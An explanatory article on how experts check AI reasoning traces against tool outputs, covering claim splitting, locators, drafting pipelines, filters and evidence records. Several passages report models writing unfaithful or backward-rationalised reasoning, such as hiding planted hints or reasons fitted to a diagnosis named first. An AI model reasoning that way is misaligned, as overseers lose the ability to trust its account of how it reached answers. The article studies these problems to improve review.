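# Expert review of AI reasoning traces: checking each claim against tool outputs

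## Reasoning traces, tool outputs and why experts check them

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, and many current systems also let them call tools, which are other programs such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that outlines organs on a scan. A reasoning trace is the record of the steps the model wrote, the calls it made and whatever the tools returned. Developers use these traces to train and grade models. Because a trace can contain mistakes that only someone trained in the subject would notice, developers first ask clinicians, physicists or financial analysts to read it. Much of the reviewers' work is comparing what the model wrote with what the tools returned. For example, if the model wrote that there is fluid around the left lung, the reviewer checks whether that follows from the scan program's output.

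### What a tool returns

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. A surrounding program sends the request and adds the reply, called the tool output, to the text from which the model continues. In an example from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the request names the tool `get_weather` and the location New York. The reply gives 72°F and partly cloudy, with a flag showing that the call raised no error. The flag covers only the call, so it would be the same if a broken thermometer had given the wrong temperature.

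Tool outputs are not always text. The protocol's earlier schema, Model Context Protocol (2025), also allows images and links to files. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest CT system built on this standard, whose ten tools return several kinds of output. One gives a probability for each of 18 chest conditions. Another produces a segmentation mask, a volume aligned with the scan that marks which points belong to an organ. Others extract single slices or adjust the contrast. Two answer questions in plain words, and their output is the opinion of a second model, which can make the same kinds of mistake as the first.

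Nobody can check a mask by reading its numbers. Rendered evidence is a tool output in a form that a person can inspect.

| Tool output | Rendered evidence | What an expert can check |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mask | Coloured overlay on the scan | Whether the outline follows the organ or the fluid |
| Region of a scan or figure | Enlarged crop | Whether the feature is there at all |
| Series of measurements | Plot with axes and units | Whether the peak or trend lies where the claim puts it |
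| Database records | Table of the relevant rows | Whether figure, date and unit match |
| Run of a program | Execution log | Which commands ran, on what input, with what errors |

*Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific figures, uses crops in this way. For one question, its argument graph links seven claims to 13 pieces of evidence from four figures, and the crops enlarge the panels involved. Experts rewrote each piece of evidence as a cautious statement of what anyone could see in the picture.

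Rendering also selects which image data the expert sees. In Roschewitz and colleagues' system, one tool picks the slice on which each marked region is largest, and the contrast setting for lungs clips every intensity outside a fixed range. An expert who sees only that slice can confirm what is on it but cannot rule out a finding on the others.

### Supported, true, faithful

A claim is the smallest statement in a trace that a reviewer can judge on its own. Its locator points to the exact tool output, image region or log line that serves as evidence. The claim is supported if it follows from that evidence, even if the evidence is wrong. It is true if it describes the world correctly. A trace as a whole is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

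Suppose a doctor asks about a lung nodule and remarks that it looks about 20 mm wide. The measuring tool returns 14 mm. The real width is 9 mm. The model recommends a biopsy, and what tipped it was the doctor's remark. Its trace could then read in any of these ways:

- "The nodule is 14 mm wide, so I recommend a biopsy." The width is supported, but it is false and it was not the reason.
- "The nodule is 9 mm wide, so I recommend a biopsy." The width is true, but no output supports it and it was not the reason either.
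- "I am going by the doctor's figure of 20 mm, so I recommend a biopsy." This is faithful, with a width that is both false and unsupported.

In finance, *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether the trace supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Its automated auditor first looks for support in the tool outputs, the retrieved text and any calculation whose inputs appear in the trace. It does not count the model's own reasoning as evidence. A claim that repeats a tool's error still passes this stage. A later stage checks whether the claim is true. With GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of claims were true but unsupported by the trace, while only 0.9% of responses contained a claim that was both unsupported and refuted. Depending on the system, between 42.72% and 91.45% of unsupported claims were true, so a reviewer who treated every unsupported claim as false would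 have rejected many true ones.

Reviewers can choose how strictly to read "supported". The grading instructions in *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, require the evidence to explicitly contain every important fact in a claim and rule out plausible inference and general knowledge. This standard works for what is visible on a screen, but it is harder to apply in medicine, where reading a scan already takes a good deal of general knowledge.

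Expert review is least able to establish faithfulness, because a tool output can show that a sentence in the trace is well founded but not that it influenced the model. When Roschewitz and colleagues planted hints that influenced their system's findings, the system acknowledged the hint in its traces in only 37.0% of cases.

### What curated traces are for

One use of reviewed traces is fine-tuning, the further training of a model on selected examples. In *CoTEVer*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) proposed training a model on explanations that annotators had corrected, and using the faulty originals as examples of what to make less likely. If reviewers missed a false step, the model would be trained to write it.

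A corrected trace can also serve as the reference solution in a benchmark. In *MedCTA* (2026), for instance, clinicians may revise a chain of tool calls that the tested system never sees. Graders can then compare the system's choice of tools, intermediate evidence and final answer with the reference.

The remaining use of a reasoning trace is as a record. The chest CT system keeps a running scratchpad that links findings in its report to the tool results behind them, so that a clinician can check those results later.

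These uses require different properties. A reference solution has to be true, or grading against it will penalise better answers. A record used to find out why a system went wrong is of limited help if it doesn't reflect the system's actual reasoning, even if every line matches its evidence.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

A reasoning trace can contain wrong steps and still end in the right answer. Keeping every trace with a right answer would therefore let some errors through, though it would be far cheaper than paying experts to read the steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to hard physics questions. Of these, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of the 154 contained a false step.

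Most of those false steps did not affect the conclusion. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were arithmetic or algebra slips that did not change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument. In one, the model correctly answered that a mute on a violin's bridge lowers a certain resonance frequency, but it argued from the amplitude of the vibration. Someone who wants to know whether the argument holds would therefore count two faulty traces in 154, while someone who will train a model on every line would count 24. The count of 24 is a matter of judgement, since the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of those cases.

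Medicine looks worse, though the evidence is thinner. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model got 95% of diagnoses right, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. That figure counts traces with any incorrect step, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses depended on one. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) found that Claude often gave the correct diagnosis for a heart recording but misread the signal. Claude named the diagnosis before giving its reasons, which suggests that it fitted the reasons to the answer.

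Images seem to be a weak point more generally. In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44. About three quarters of the errors were misreadings of images, which a reviewer can hardly catch without seeing the image.

The answer key can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from the published benchmark they used and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. On those questions, a filter that keeps only traces whose answers match the key would keep the ones that share its mistake.

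### History

Large-scale human checking of individual reasoning steps began with mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) places it among the first large datasets of its kind. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. For most of the project, they received solutions that the scoring model then in use rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and they stopped at the first incorrect step. To join this phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers used the labels to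 train a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions, and it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. A model trained on final answers alone did worse. The two training sets were not comparable, but a smaller controlled comparison also favoured training on step labels.

Checking claims about the world requires outside evidence, which the next datasets supplied. CoTEVer, a toolkit by Kim and colleagues, retrieved web documents for each step of an explanation written by GPT-3. Annotators rated each step from one to five stars, marked the document they had relied on (an early form of locator) and wrote a better version where the explanation was wrong. In a sample of 300 explanations behind wrong answers, false facts made up 43% of the error cases and outdated facts 22%. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced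 REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 answers containing 3,360 steps. Its annotators judged separately whether a step was relevant, whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported it and whether it followed from earlier steps. One answer gave Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concluded that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong but the inference is sound, and REVEAL records both judgements. Annotators found 87.5% of the logical steps correct, but only 43.8% of the factual steps fully supported. Lack of support did not reliably indicate falsehood, since 21 of the 40 unsupported steps that the researchers examined were correct.

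### What tools have added since

In CoTEVer and REVEAL, the evidence came from a search made after the model had finished. A model with tools requests evidence while it is still working, and a badly chosen call spoils the steps that follow. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) designed the labelling in *ToolComp* around this problem. Their traces use the common ReAct format, in which the model writes a thought, names an action (the tool), gives the action's input and receives an observation (the tool output), then starts again. Annotators marked the thought, action and input separately. If any of them was wrong, they rewrote it before the model went on, so that later steps built on the corrected version. They produced 1,731 step labels over 485 tasks. They counted a step as correct if it was a reasonable move towards the answer, which is a looser test than whether a claim matches an output, and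 they did not label the output itself.

Tools also give AI systems new ways to fail. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) lists agents that choose a tool unable to do the job, use the right tool wrongly, or misunderstand the results, errors or status it returns. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system effectively ignored the evidence it had retrieved. It reported that a toy company's shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, although the retrieved prices implied a fall of about 17%. A reader of the finished analysis would have had no particular reason to doubt the figure. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Co-audit* that checking grows harder as outputs become more complex, partly because AI systems' mistakes do not follow the patterns readers know from human authors.

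### From draft to audit

A trace that is to become training data or a reference solution passes through roughly these steps:

1. A model works on the question with its tools and produces a draft, the trace as it stands before any expert has changed it.
2. Automatic filters discard drafts with obvious faults, such as failed calls or missing outputs.
3. People or programs split the draft into claims and give each one a locator.
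4. An expert compares the claims with the rendered evidence, then corrects, deletes or keeps them.
5. Other reviewers approve the result or send it back. Where they disagree, a third and usually more senior person decides, which is called adjudication.
6. Some time after approval, someone checks a sample again. This is the audit. (Gordon and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any human evaluation of a model's response.)

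This order is a composite of several projects' workflows, and individual projects merge or skip steps. For example, Nath and colleagues' annotators corrected each of the model's steps while it was still working, so they had no finished draft to revise.

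## How draft traces are produced and what errors they contain

Developers use a model to draft the traces because writing thousands by hand would be slow and expensive. They usually choose a large commercial model, since smaller open models use tools poorly until they are trained to do so. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDVISTAGYM*, found that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 55.08% on six sets of medical image questions without tools and only 43.98% with them. The errors that experts find in the drafts depend a good deal on what information the drafting model had at the start and where its tool outputs came from.

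### Drafting with and without the answer

In the simplest arrangement, the model works forwards from the question. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 answer questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans and tissue slides by calling real tools, such as a zoom function, programs that outline organs, and search engines for medical literature. Each call returned a real output, which GPT-5 used to choose its next step. They then used the correct answer to filter the finished drafts. If a tool outlined the wrong structure, the draft contains that outline and whatever GPT-5 concluded from it.

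In *Ophiuchus*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept tool errors out of their drafts. GPT-5 again generated the reasoning and selected the tools, but the researchers answered each call with the correct output, such as the dataset's own mask of a tumour. Although an expert can still check claims against such a mask, a model trained on these drafts will later use real tools, whose outlines contain mistakes. A separate test by the same group suggests that such mistakes matter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 54.9% on seven benchmarks when given crops around the correct region, and 50.2% with crops it selected itself.

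To teach their model to recover from mistakes, Jiang and colleagues also looked for questions that an early version had answered wrongly and a later version had answered correctly using different tools. They merged the two attempts into one trace, which can therefore show a self-correction that didn't happen in any single run.

Other developers tell the drafting model what it should find. *Med-Agentic* (Zhou, Sheng and Shen, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write reasoning for labelled medical images. Where the dataset marked a lesion's position, the prompt contained the box around the lesion, a request for only the reasoning that leads there, and the instruction "Act as if you discovered the lesion yourself." Gemini wrote three quarters of the full traces from the image, the dataset's labels and a log of earlier observations. A program assembled the remaining quarter by arranging existing observations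 in an order set by a clinician. The traces contain no calls to outside programs, and each observation is a short text under a heading such as margin or density.

If the model is given the answer, it can draft a trace for any question whose answer is known. Without the answer, it produces no usable draft for the questions it cannot solve, which may be the ones most worth training on. But a model that has the answer can reason backwards, starting from the diagnosis and picking observations that lead to it. Similarly, a radiologist who has already read the biopsy report looks straight at the right spot and passes over the other shadows on the scan. Their notes may be accurate in every line and still teach a trainee little about how to find the spot.

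### Measuring reasoning written backwards

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried to measure how strongly a known answer shapes a trace. They gave a model a question and a finished answer, asked it for the reasoning in between, and computed three scores:

- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the trace. It leaves out words that were already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
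- **Trajectory anchoring** compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view. For a question Q, an answer A and the trace so far R, it is the average of H(Q, R) − H(Q, A, R) over all positions, where H is the entropy of the model's prediction. Suppose four continuations are equally likely without the answer and only two with it. Entropy then falls from 2 bits to 1, and that position contributes 1.
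- **Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much easier the trace makes the answer to predict. If the answer carries 2 bits of surprise per word given the question alone, and 0.5 bits given the question and the trace, the trace has removed three quarters of the surprise and the score is 0.75. A sound derivation also makes its conclusion easier to predict, so only an unusually high score is suspicious.

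In tests by Peng and colleagues, telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its traces repeat slightly less of the answer but depend on it more from word to word. The tests used 5,000 chat questions per method, with scores rescaled so that reasoning written without the answer is at the low end and a plain copy of the answer is at the high end. With the instruction, lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 40.2 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 50.6, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. A more threatening version of the instruction brought trajectory anchoring to 52.7.

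The researchers compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and have to keep the bear in mind to avoid it. The scores fit that explanation but do not establish it. A reader might not notice the difference. Two other models rated how much each trace seemed to depend on the answer, with higher scores meaning more dependence. The instruction changed the average rating from 3.56 to 3.59 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and from 4.48 to 4.38 with GPT-5.4.

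An outline worked better. The model first listed abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without giving the number, and then wrote the reasoning to fit them. All three scores fell, to 30.3, 33.3 and 40.8.

These experiments used a small model and general chat questions, with no tools. The effect could be weaker in a trace with tools, because the tool outputs determine part of the wording whether or not the model knows the answer. Still, Gemini's instruction to act as if it had discovered the lesion looks much like the remedy that failed.

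It is less clear whether backwards reasoning makes worse training data. Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on traces written with the answer in view, and to 40.0% after training on outline-first traces. But the training questions contained little mathematics of that kind, which probably explains much of the drop. On a chat benchmark, in a comparison using 16,000 questions, traces written with the answer led to a score of 44.0, ordinary forward reasoning to 45.2 and outline-first traces to 48.2. The medical results suggest that seeing the answer can help. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the diagnosis from the drafting of their medical traces, the trained model scored 67.2% on familiar kinds of image, against 69.7% with the original drafts, and 52.9% on unfamiliar kinds, against 56.5%. Knowing the diagnosis seems to have helped Gemini write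 more useful observations, even if it also shaped the order and emphasis.

### Automatic filters

The simplest automatic check is on format. In the medical project, a program rejected replies that were not valid JSON (a standard data format), ran too long, or had a short label containing any of 317 disease names. About 7.6% of first replies failed. Another filter searched for 74 phrases that refer to hidden information, such as "within the box" or "as the label says". It rejected roughly 4.1% of replies over the whole project, and 0.9% once the researchers had settled on their prompts. Full traces also had to use only the headings the model had selected when planning, and 89.1% passed the structural checks. Because the phrase filter checks only wording, a draft can pass it and still depend on the answer at every step, as Peng and colleagues' trajectory scores show.

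Traces can also contain faulty tool calls. In *VGR-Searcher*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions by searching the web for text and images. They examined 3,609 traces that ended in the correct answer and found at least one faulty call in 40.09% of them. The table compares that collection with a later one in which a program checked the calls as the model made them.

| Fault in a trace with a correct answer | Without checks | With checks and retries |
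|---|---|---|
| Malformed call, such as an empty search query | 8.89% | 4.80% |
| Web address on a site not mentioned before, which then failed to open | 12.99% | 4.10% |
| Reference to an image that does not exist | 23.73% | 4.80% |
| At least one of these | 40.09% | 9.76% |

When a turn failed the check, the model rewrote it from the same starting point, up to three times, because discarding every flagged trace would have removed two fifths of the correct ones. The model received no message about the error, and the final trace omits the rejected attempts. Some faults still got through, because the model retried a turn with several calls only if all of them failed, and after the third retry the program ran the last attempt even if it had failed the check.

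The share of correct final answers hardly changed, so most of the faulty calls had probably not affected the answer. They would still have been harmful as training data, because a model trained on the traces learns to write the calls themselves. The procedure also makes the trace a less accurate record, since it shows a cleaner run than the one that took place. It tests only whether a call is valid, so a model that opens the right page and misquotes it will pass.

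Many projects next filter drafts by answer matching. Lu and colleagues discarded drafts with a wrong final answer, as did Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-5 had got wrong without tools and right with them, so that the tool output was likely to matter. They added a small number that GPT-5 could answer without tools, to teach their model when not to call one. As the physics solutions described earlier showed, a matching answer is little evidence that the individual steps are correct.

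The last automatic filter is a grade from a model. In Lu and colleagues' project, GPT-5 graded each surviving trace on a four-point scale for how well its reasoning guided tool use, and the grades decided which traces to keep and how much weight to give them. GPT-5 had also written those traces, so if it misread an image while drafting, it may well misread the same image while grading.

Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, likewise used one model, GPT-4o-mini, both to draft traces and to verify them. Verification reduced 43,500 candidate tasks to 28,500. Experts in AI, programming and science then checked this filtering by rating 50 random samples, half from the kept set and half from the discarded set. On a scale from 1 to 7, the kept traces averaged 6.12 and the discarded ones 4.55. The kept tasks averaged 5.86 and the discarded ones 4.61.

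The filter evidently keeps better traces than it discards, but it also discards usable ones, since a 4 on this scale means "acceptable" and a 5 means "good". The size of the gap is uncertain because the experts rated only 25 samples on each side, with no indication that they did so blind. The ratings also cover whole traces, so traces with a high average rating can still contain occasional false claims, and experts still have to read the surviving drafts line by line.

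### Errors an expert will meet

The table below illustrates six kinds of error with an invented abdominal scan. The tools measured a 23 mm lesion in the liver and a 41 mm cyst in the right kidney, and a classifier estimated a 0.58 probability that the lesion is malignant.

| Error | What the record contains | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented observation | No tool output about the lymph nodes | "The lymph nodes are not enlarged." |
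| Misread value | Liver lesion, 23 mm | "The liver lesion measures 32 mm." |
| Result credited to the wrong object | Kidney cyst, 41 mm | "The liver lesion measures 41 mm." |
| Conclusion stronger than the evidence | Probability of malignancy, 0.58 | "The classifier confirms that the lesion is malignant." |
| Hindsight wording | A prompt that named the diagnosis | "As the label says, this is a carcinoma." |
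| Redundant tool call | Liver lesion, 23 mm, from an earlier call | A second, identical request to measure the lesion |

A misread value is the easiest of these to settle if the reviewer has the output. A result credited to the wrong object is harder to spot because the number does appear in the record, and a program that only searches the outputs for "41 mm" would accept it. The reviewer has to check the overlay to see which structure the tool measured. Boxes can also be in the wrong place. When clinicians redrew the lesion boxes for a sample of Zhou and colleagues' medical images, the overlap between their boxes and Gemini's covered at least half of the combined area in 87.5% of cases. In the other 12.5%, a correct description may have been attached to the wrong patch of tissue.

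A trace can contain conclusions that go beyond the evidence even when its answer is right. One question Ashraf and colleagues gave their trained system required a calculation using the average height of women in the Philippines, as given in a particular 2023 article. The search tool returned no article. Instead, it gave about 150 cm as the historical average, along with an assumed number of colours in a company's logo. The system put both numbers into its equation and got 563.9, the expected answer. This trace would have passed format, execution and answer checks, but an expert would notice that the article named in the question never appears in it.

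In another of their examples, the system had to add the calories of two foods shown in a table. It correctly answered 176 but did not log the two values it had read or the addition. The values were in the image, so this is not quite an invented observation, but a reviewer cannot check the answer against the log and must go back to the image and do the addition.

A model trained on redundant tool calls learns to repeat itself, even though those calls do not make any sentence in the trace false. Ashraf and colleagues describe a rival system that had to work out how many boxes of eggs a recipe for twelve servings required. It made the same call several times, received much the same reply each time, and answered one box instead of two. Calls that are not repeats can also be pointless. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a medical system with external tools chose tools that did not fit the image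 in 18.4% of its calls, judging by what the dataset's annotations covered. Those annotations may have gaps, so some of the calls may have been reasonable. Training can reduce unnecessary calls. After training, Jiang and colleagues' system called a tool in only 3.3% of the cases that its base model could already answer without one.

### How common the errors are

Faulty calls are easy to count because they leave an error in the log. Two of Guo and colleagues' categories, images that did not exist and failed addresses on sites not mentioned before, amount to invention. Their rates measure errors in the model's calls, not in what it then reported.

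A misreported tool result produces no error message, because the call itself succeeded. The mistake shows only when someone compares the claim with the recorded output. AgenticFinBench found a low rate of unsupported and refuted claims for GPT-6 Astra. That rate includes claims that went wrong for other reasons, so misreported tool outputs should be rarer still. But it applies to a leading model working with text and numbers. Misreadings of images appear to be much more frequent, judging by the medical cases described earlier.

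Two clinicians checked 200 of Zhou and colleagues' medical traces for hindsight wording after the traces had passed the phrase filter. Neither clinician saw the generated labels or the other's verdicts. They judged 186 traces faithful and forward-looking and 11 borderline, and found hindsight wording in 3. "Faithful" meant only that the reasoning could plausibly have come before the diagnosis. For most of these traces, Gemini had the dataset's labels from the start.

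The researchers then removed the three traces and others from similar images. This took 168 traces out of a pool that they put at 179,480. If hindsight wording were as common throughout the pool as in the sample, about 2,700 traces would contain it, and most of those would remain after the removal. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the true number could be several times smaller or larger.

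## How each claim is tied to a tool output

Before an expert can compare a draft with its tool outputs, someone has to decide what the draft claims and where the evidence for each claim should be. Take an invented example. A model receives a CT scan of the abdomen and calls a tool that looks for lesions. The tool returns a diameter of 23 mm for a lesion in the liver, and an overlay that shows only that the lesion lies in the right lobe. The model loads no earlier scan. It then writes: "The lesion in segment VII measures 2.3 cm and has grown since the last scan, so the patient needs a biopsy." (Radiologists divide the liver into eight numbered segments.)

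### Splitting a paragraph into claims

That sentence contains four claims, about the lesion's size, its location, its growth and the need for a biopsy. A reviewer who has to give one verdict on the whole sentence might compare 2.3 cm with 23 mm, see that they match, and approve all four claims.

The simplest way to divide a trace is by sentence. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 traces in *When the Chain Breaks* and got 2,030 sentences. They treated 1,171 of these as checkable and set aside the rest, which were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach". Skipping those remarks spares reviewers a lot of reading, but dividing by sentence would not split the sentence about the liver.

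*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits text more finely. The system helps researchers check a model's answers about scientific papers, and it uses a second model to extract the claims. The instructions require each claim to be atomic (a single assertion), faithful to the text it came from, decontextualised (understandable on its own), verifiable and declarative. A claim can be faithful in this sense even if the text doesn't reflect how the first model reached its answer.

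It can be hard to make a claim both atomic and understandable on its own. If a program cuts the liver sentence at every verb, one of the pieces is "has grown". A reviewer who sees only this piece doesn't know what has grown or since when. The split also removes the word "so", which showed why the model recommended a biopsy. The usual remedy is to write the missing words back in: "The liver lesion on this scan is larger than it was on the patient's previous scan." But rewriting a claim can change its meaning, for example by adding a date that the model never gave. One participant in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study blamed many language-model errors on "stripping context" and wanted help finding the original passage. It therefore seems sensible to keep the model's own sentence next to each rewritten claim.

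A claim has no agreed size. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their claim extraction on 50 biomedical abstracts in which annotators had marked whole sentences as claims. It recovered 88% of the marked claims, but only 63% of the claims it extracted matched a marked one. Most of the others were valid claims that the annotators had not marked separately. The missed 12% are more worrying, because a claim that is not on the list is never checked.

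Requirements that combine several conditions also cause disagreements. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had their program Sauron grade an AI assistant's work against 2,586 requirements. Sauron disagreed with the human graders on 65. In 34 of these, Sauron marked a requirement as failed because of its exact wording or a single subclause, while the humans considered it satisfied overall. One requirement gave a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the assistant had written only "May 22". If the day and the year had been separate requirements, Sauron and the humans would have disagreed only about the year.

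### The evidence record

Sauron uses language models to do the grading. One part, the investigator, searches the assistant's files and the log of its actions, and proposes claims that bear on each requirement. Another part looks up the source of each claim and checks it. Only claims that pass can support a verdict. No expert takes part, but human reviewers could use the same records, which have these main fields:

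| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement | "The stored house-fund goal is $20,000." |
| Evidence type | One of 12 kinds of fact | A value in the final state of the assistant's environment |
| Locator | The exact place to look | The entry `budget.house_fund.goal` |
| Status | Verified or rejected, with a reason for any rejection | Verified |

The evidence type determines which kind of locator the record needs and how Sauron checks the claim. A program compares claims of exact fact, such as the $20,000 goal, with the stored value. A claim that needs interpretation goes to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence it.

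A locator should be as narrow as possible. In a spreadsheet, Sauron can cite a single cell by giving the sheet and the cell address. If a locator gave only the name of a large workbook, the reviewer would have to search for the figure and might pick the wrong one.

Sauron also keeps the records it rejects. In one example, the investigator claimed that the assistant had emailed a report, but the source it cited could not be found. The claim failed at that point, and the investigator received the reason. A revised claim gets a new record and the old one stays, so an auditor can see what the investigator tried.

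On the 2,586 requirements, Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.92 for the best competing systems. F1 combines the share of failures that a program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In a smaller test with 860 verdicts, Sanayei and colleagues had Sauron accept any claim whose source it could retrieve, without checking whether the source supported the claim, and the score fell by 0.03. It fell by 0.15 when they instead removed Sauron's access to the log of the assistant's actions. Access to the log therefore mattered more than the check on each claim. Both versions still required valid locators, so the test doesn't show how much the locators contributed.

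### Order, discrepancy and absence

Many claims need only one locator, but a claim about order needs two. To show that the assistant looked up a bank account before reporting a total, the record must point to both the lookup and the report, and a program then compares their positions in the log. To test Sauron, Sanayei and colleagues planted 13 kinds of fault in recorded runs and subtracted its false alarm rate from its detection rate. Sauron scored lowest, at 0.69, when they had moved an action out of order, and scored at least 0.90 on each of the other 12 faults.

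A claim that two sources disagree needs a locator for each source. In one example, the assistant's saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data it had retrieved came to $1,832.48. With a locator for the report alone, a reader could find the $1,147 figure but no evidence that it was wrong.

A claim that something did not happen is harder to tie to a tool output because there is none to point to. If the claim is that the assistant never called a certain tool, the record can only name the tool. Sanayei and colleagues do not count this name as evidence, but Sauron uses it to search every tool call in the log.

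An ordinary search that finds nothing is not enough to show that something is absent. The investigator may have searched for the wrong word, or the item may be in material it didn't see. By default, it sees only the first 6,000 characters of a logged event and at most 20 search results.

Even if a complete check of the log finds no call to a particular tool, the assistant might have done the same thing another way. For example, it might have sent a message from a script without ever calling its email tool. To check broader claims about what the assistant did or didn't do, the investigator has to read the relevant parts of the log.

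The record for a scan needs to give the range of slices that someone examined, because one clean slice cannot rule out a finding on the others. Claims with "all" or "every" need similar care, since ten correct entries in a table of 200 do not show that the whole table is correct. When Sauron handles a large group of requirements together, it uses an extra model call to check whether the evidence covers every item in such a claim.

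### Claims that rest on other claims

The claim that the patient needs a biopsy depends on other claims about the lesion and on medical knowledge about when a biopsy is worthwhile, so no measurement or region of the scan can establish it alone. An evidence graph records these dependencies by linking each claim to the claims that support it.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built evidence graphs for 191 tasks to measure how efficiently AI agents use tools. In one task, the agent audits expenses. A photographed receipt shows what an employee bought, and a policy document contains a rule about alcohol. The agent needs both to support the claim that the expense belongs in the alcohol category.

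Three experts solved each task independently, which produced 573 solutions. The team then collected the claims from each task's three solutions and traced each claim to a source, such as a page, a spreadsheet cell, a region of an image or a stretch of audio. They merged claims that meant the same thing and split those that combined several facts. Finally, they worked backwards from the required result to find any support that all three experts had left out.

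Every claim needed a source check, even when the experts agreed on it. A claim that only one expert had found could enter the graph if its source and purpose were confirmed. Two claims could be linked only if one supplied an input, a rule or an intermediate result for the other. Coming just after another step or using the same file was not enough.

The experts also specified what would count as evidence for each claim, and AI helped turn these conditions into code. They tested the conditions on deliberately wrong cases, such as the right amount on the wrong receipt. After a final human review of every graph, the collection contained 11,846 claims and 25,738 links, or about 62 claims per task. Liu and colleagues put the cost of the benchmark at about $12,000, including model evaluation. That is only about $63 per task, so it may not reflect the full value of the experts' time.

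These graphs show the evidence available in a task, and a correct trace can omit some of it. For instance, an agent might add up all the expenses at once, without computing the subtotals in the graph. To review the argument in a particular trace, an expert needs a graph of that trace.

Chen and colleagues had a language model build dependency graphs by listing the earlier steps that each step relies on. Their interface outlines in red every step that relies on a faulty one, even if that step is itself sound. In one arithmetic trace, the model borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it, and a user followed the red outlines from the wrong answer back to that error.

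Graphs can also show outputs that the model never used. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in scientific agents' traces as hypotheses, evidence, tests and so on, and to link them. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered some evidence and didn't use it. A reviewer who works only from a list of claims would miss this, because no claim's locator leads to the unused output. It would help to also list the outputs that no claim cites.

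### Records for the liver scan

The records below use the fields from Sauron, with evidence types adapted to medical images. "Open" means that nobody has judged the claim yet.

| Claim | Evidence type | Locator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The liver lesion on this scan measures 2.3 cm. | Measured value | Lesion tool, diameter: 23 mm | Open |
| 2. The lesion lies in segment VII. | Position in an image | Lesion tool, overlay: marked region in the right lobe | Open |
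| 3. The lesion is larger than on the patient's previous scan. | Comparison of two measurements | This scan: lesion tool, diameter. Previous scan: no output to cite; the log shows no call that loaded one | Open |
| 4. The patient needs a biopsy. | Conclusion from other claims | Claims 1 and 3, possibly claim 2; the draft cites no medical guideline | Open |

Writing the fourth record already takes some interpretation. The model wrote "so" after mentioning the lesion's location, size and growth, and it isn't clear whether the location was part of its argument.

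### What the reviewer sees

A locator saves little time if the reviewer then has to open a raw data file. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore put the evidence next to the trace for reviews of reasoning about time series, such as heart recordings and electricity demand. Each review card showed the question, the reference answer and the trace, along with summary statistics and a downsampled copy of the series, both recomputed from the raw data. A reviewer could check a claim that demand peaked in the afternoon, for example, without relying on any number the model had written. For forecasts, the card also showed what happened later.

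Like other rendered evidence, these cards can omit a spike that lasts for a single reading if it falls between two points of the thinned-out series. A reviewer might then wrongly reject a trace that mentions the spike.

Two doctoral students each used the cards to rate 1,000 traces and gave the same pass or fail verdict on 96.6% of them. But both passed more than 94% of the traces, and two people passing traces at random at those rates would agree about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the cards with a plainer display, so the result doesn't show whether the cards made the students more accurate or faster.

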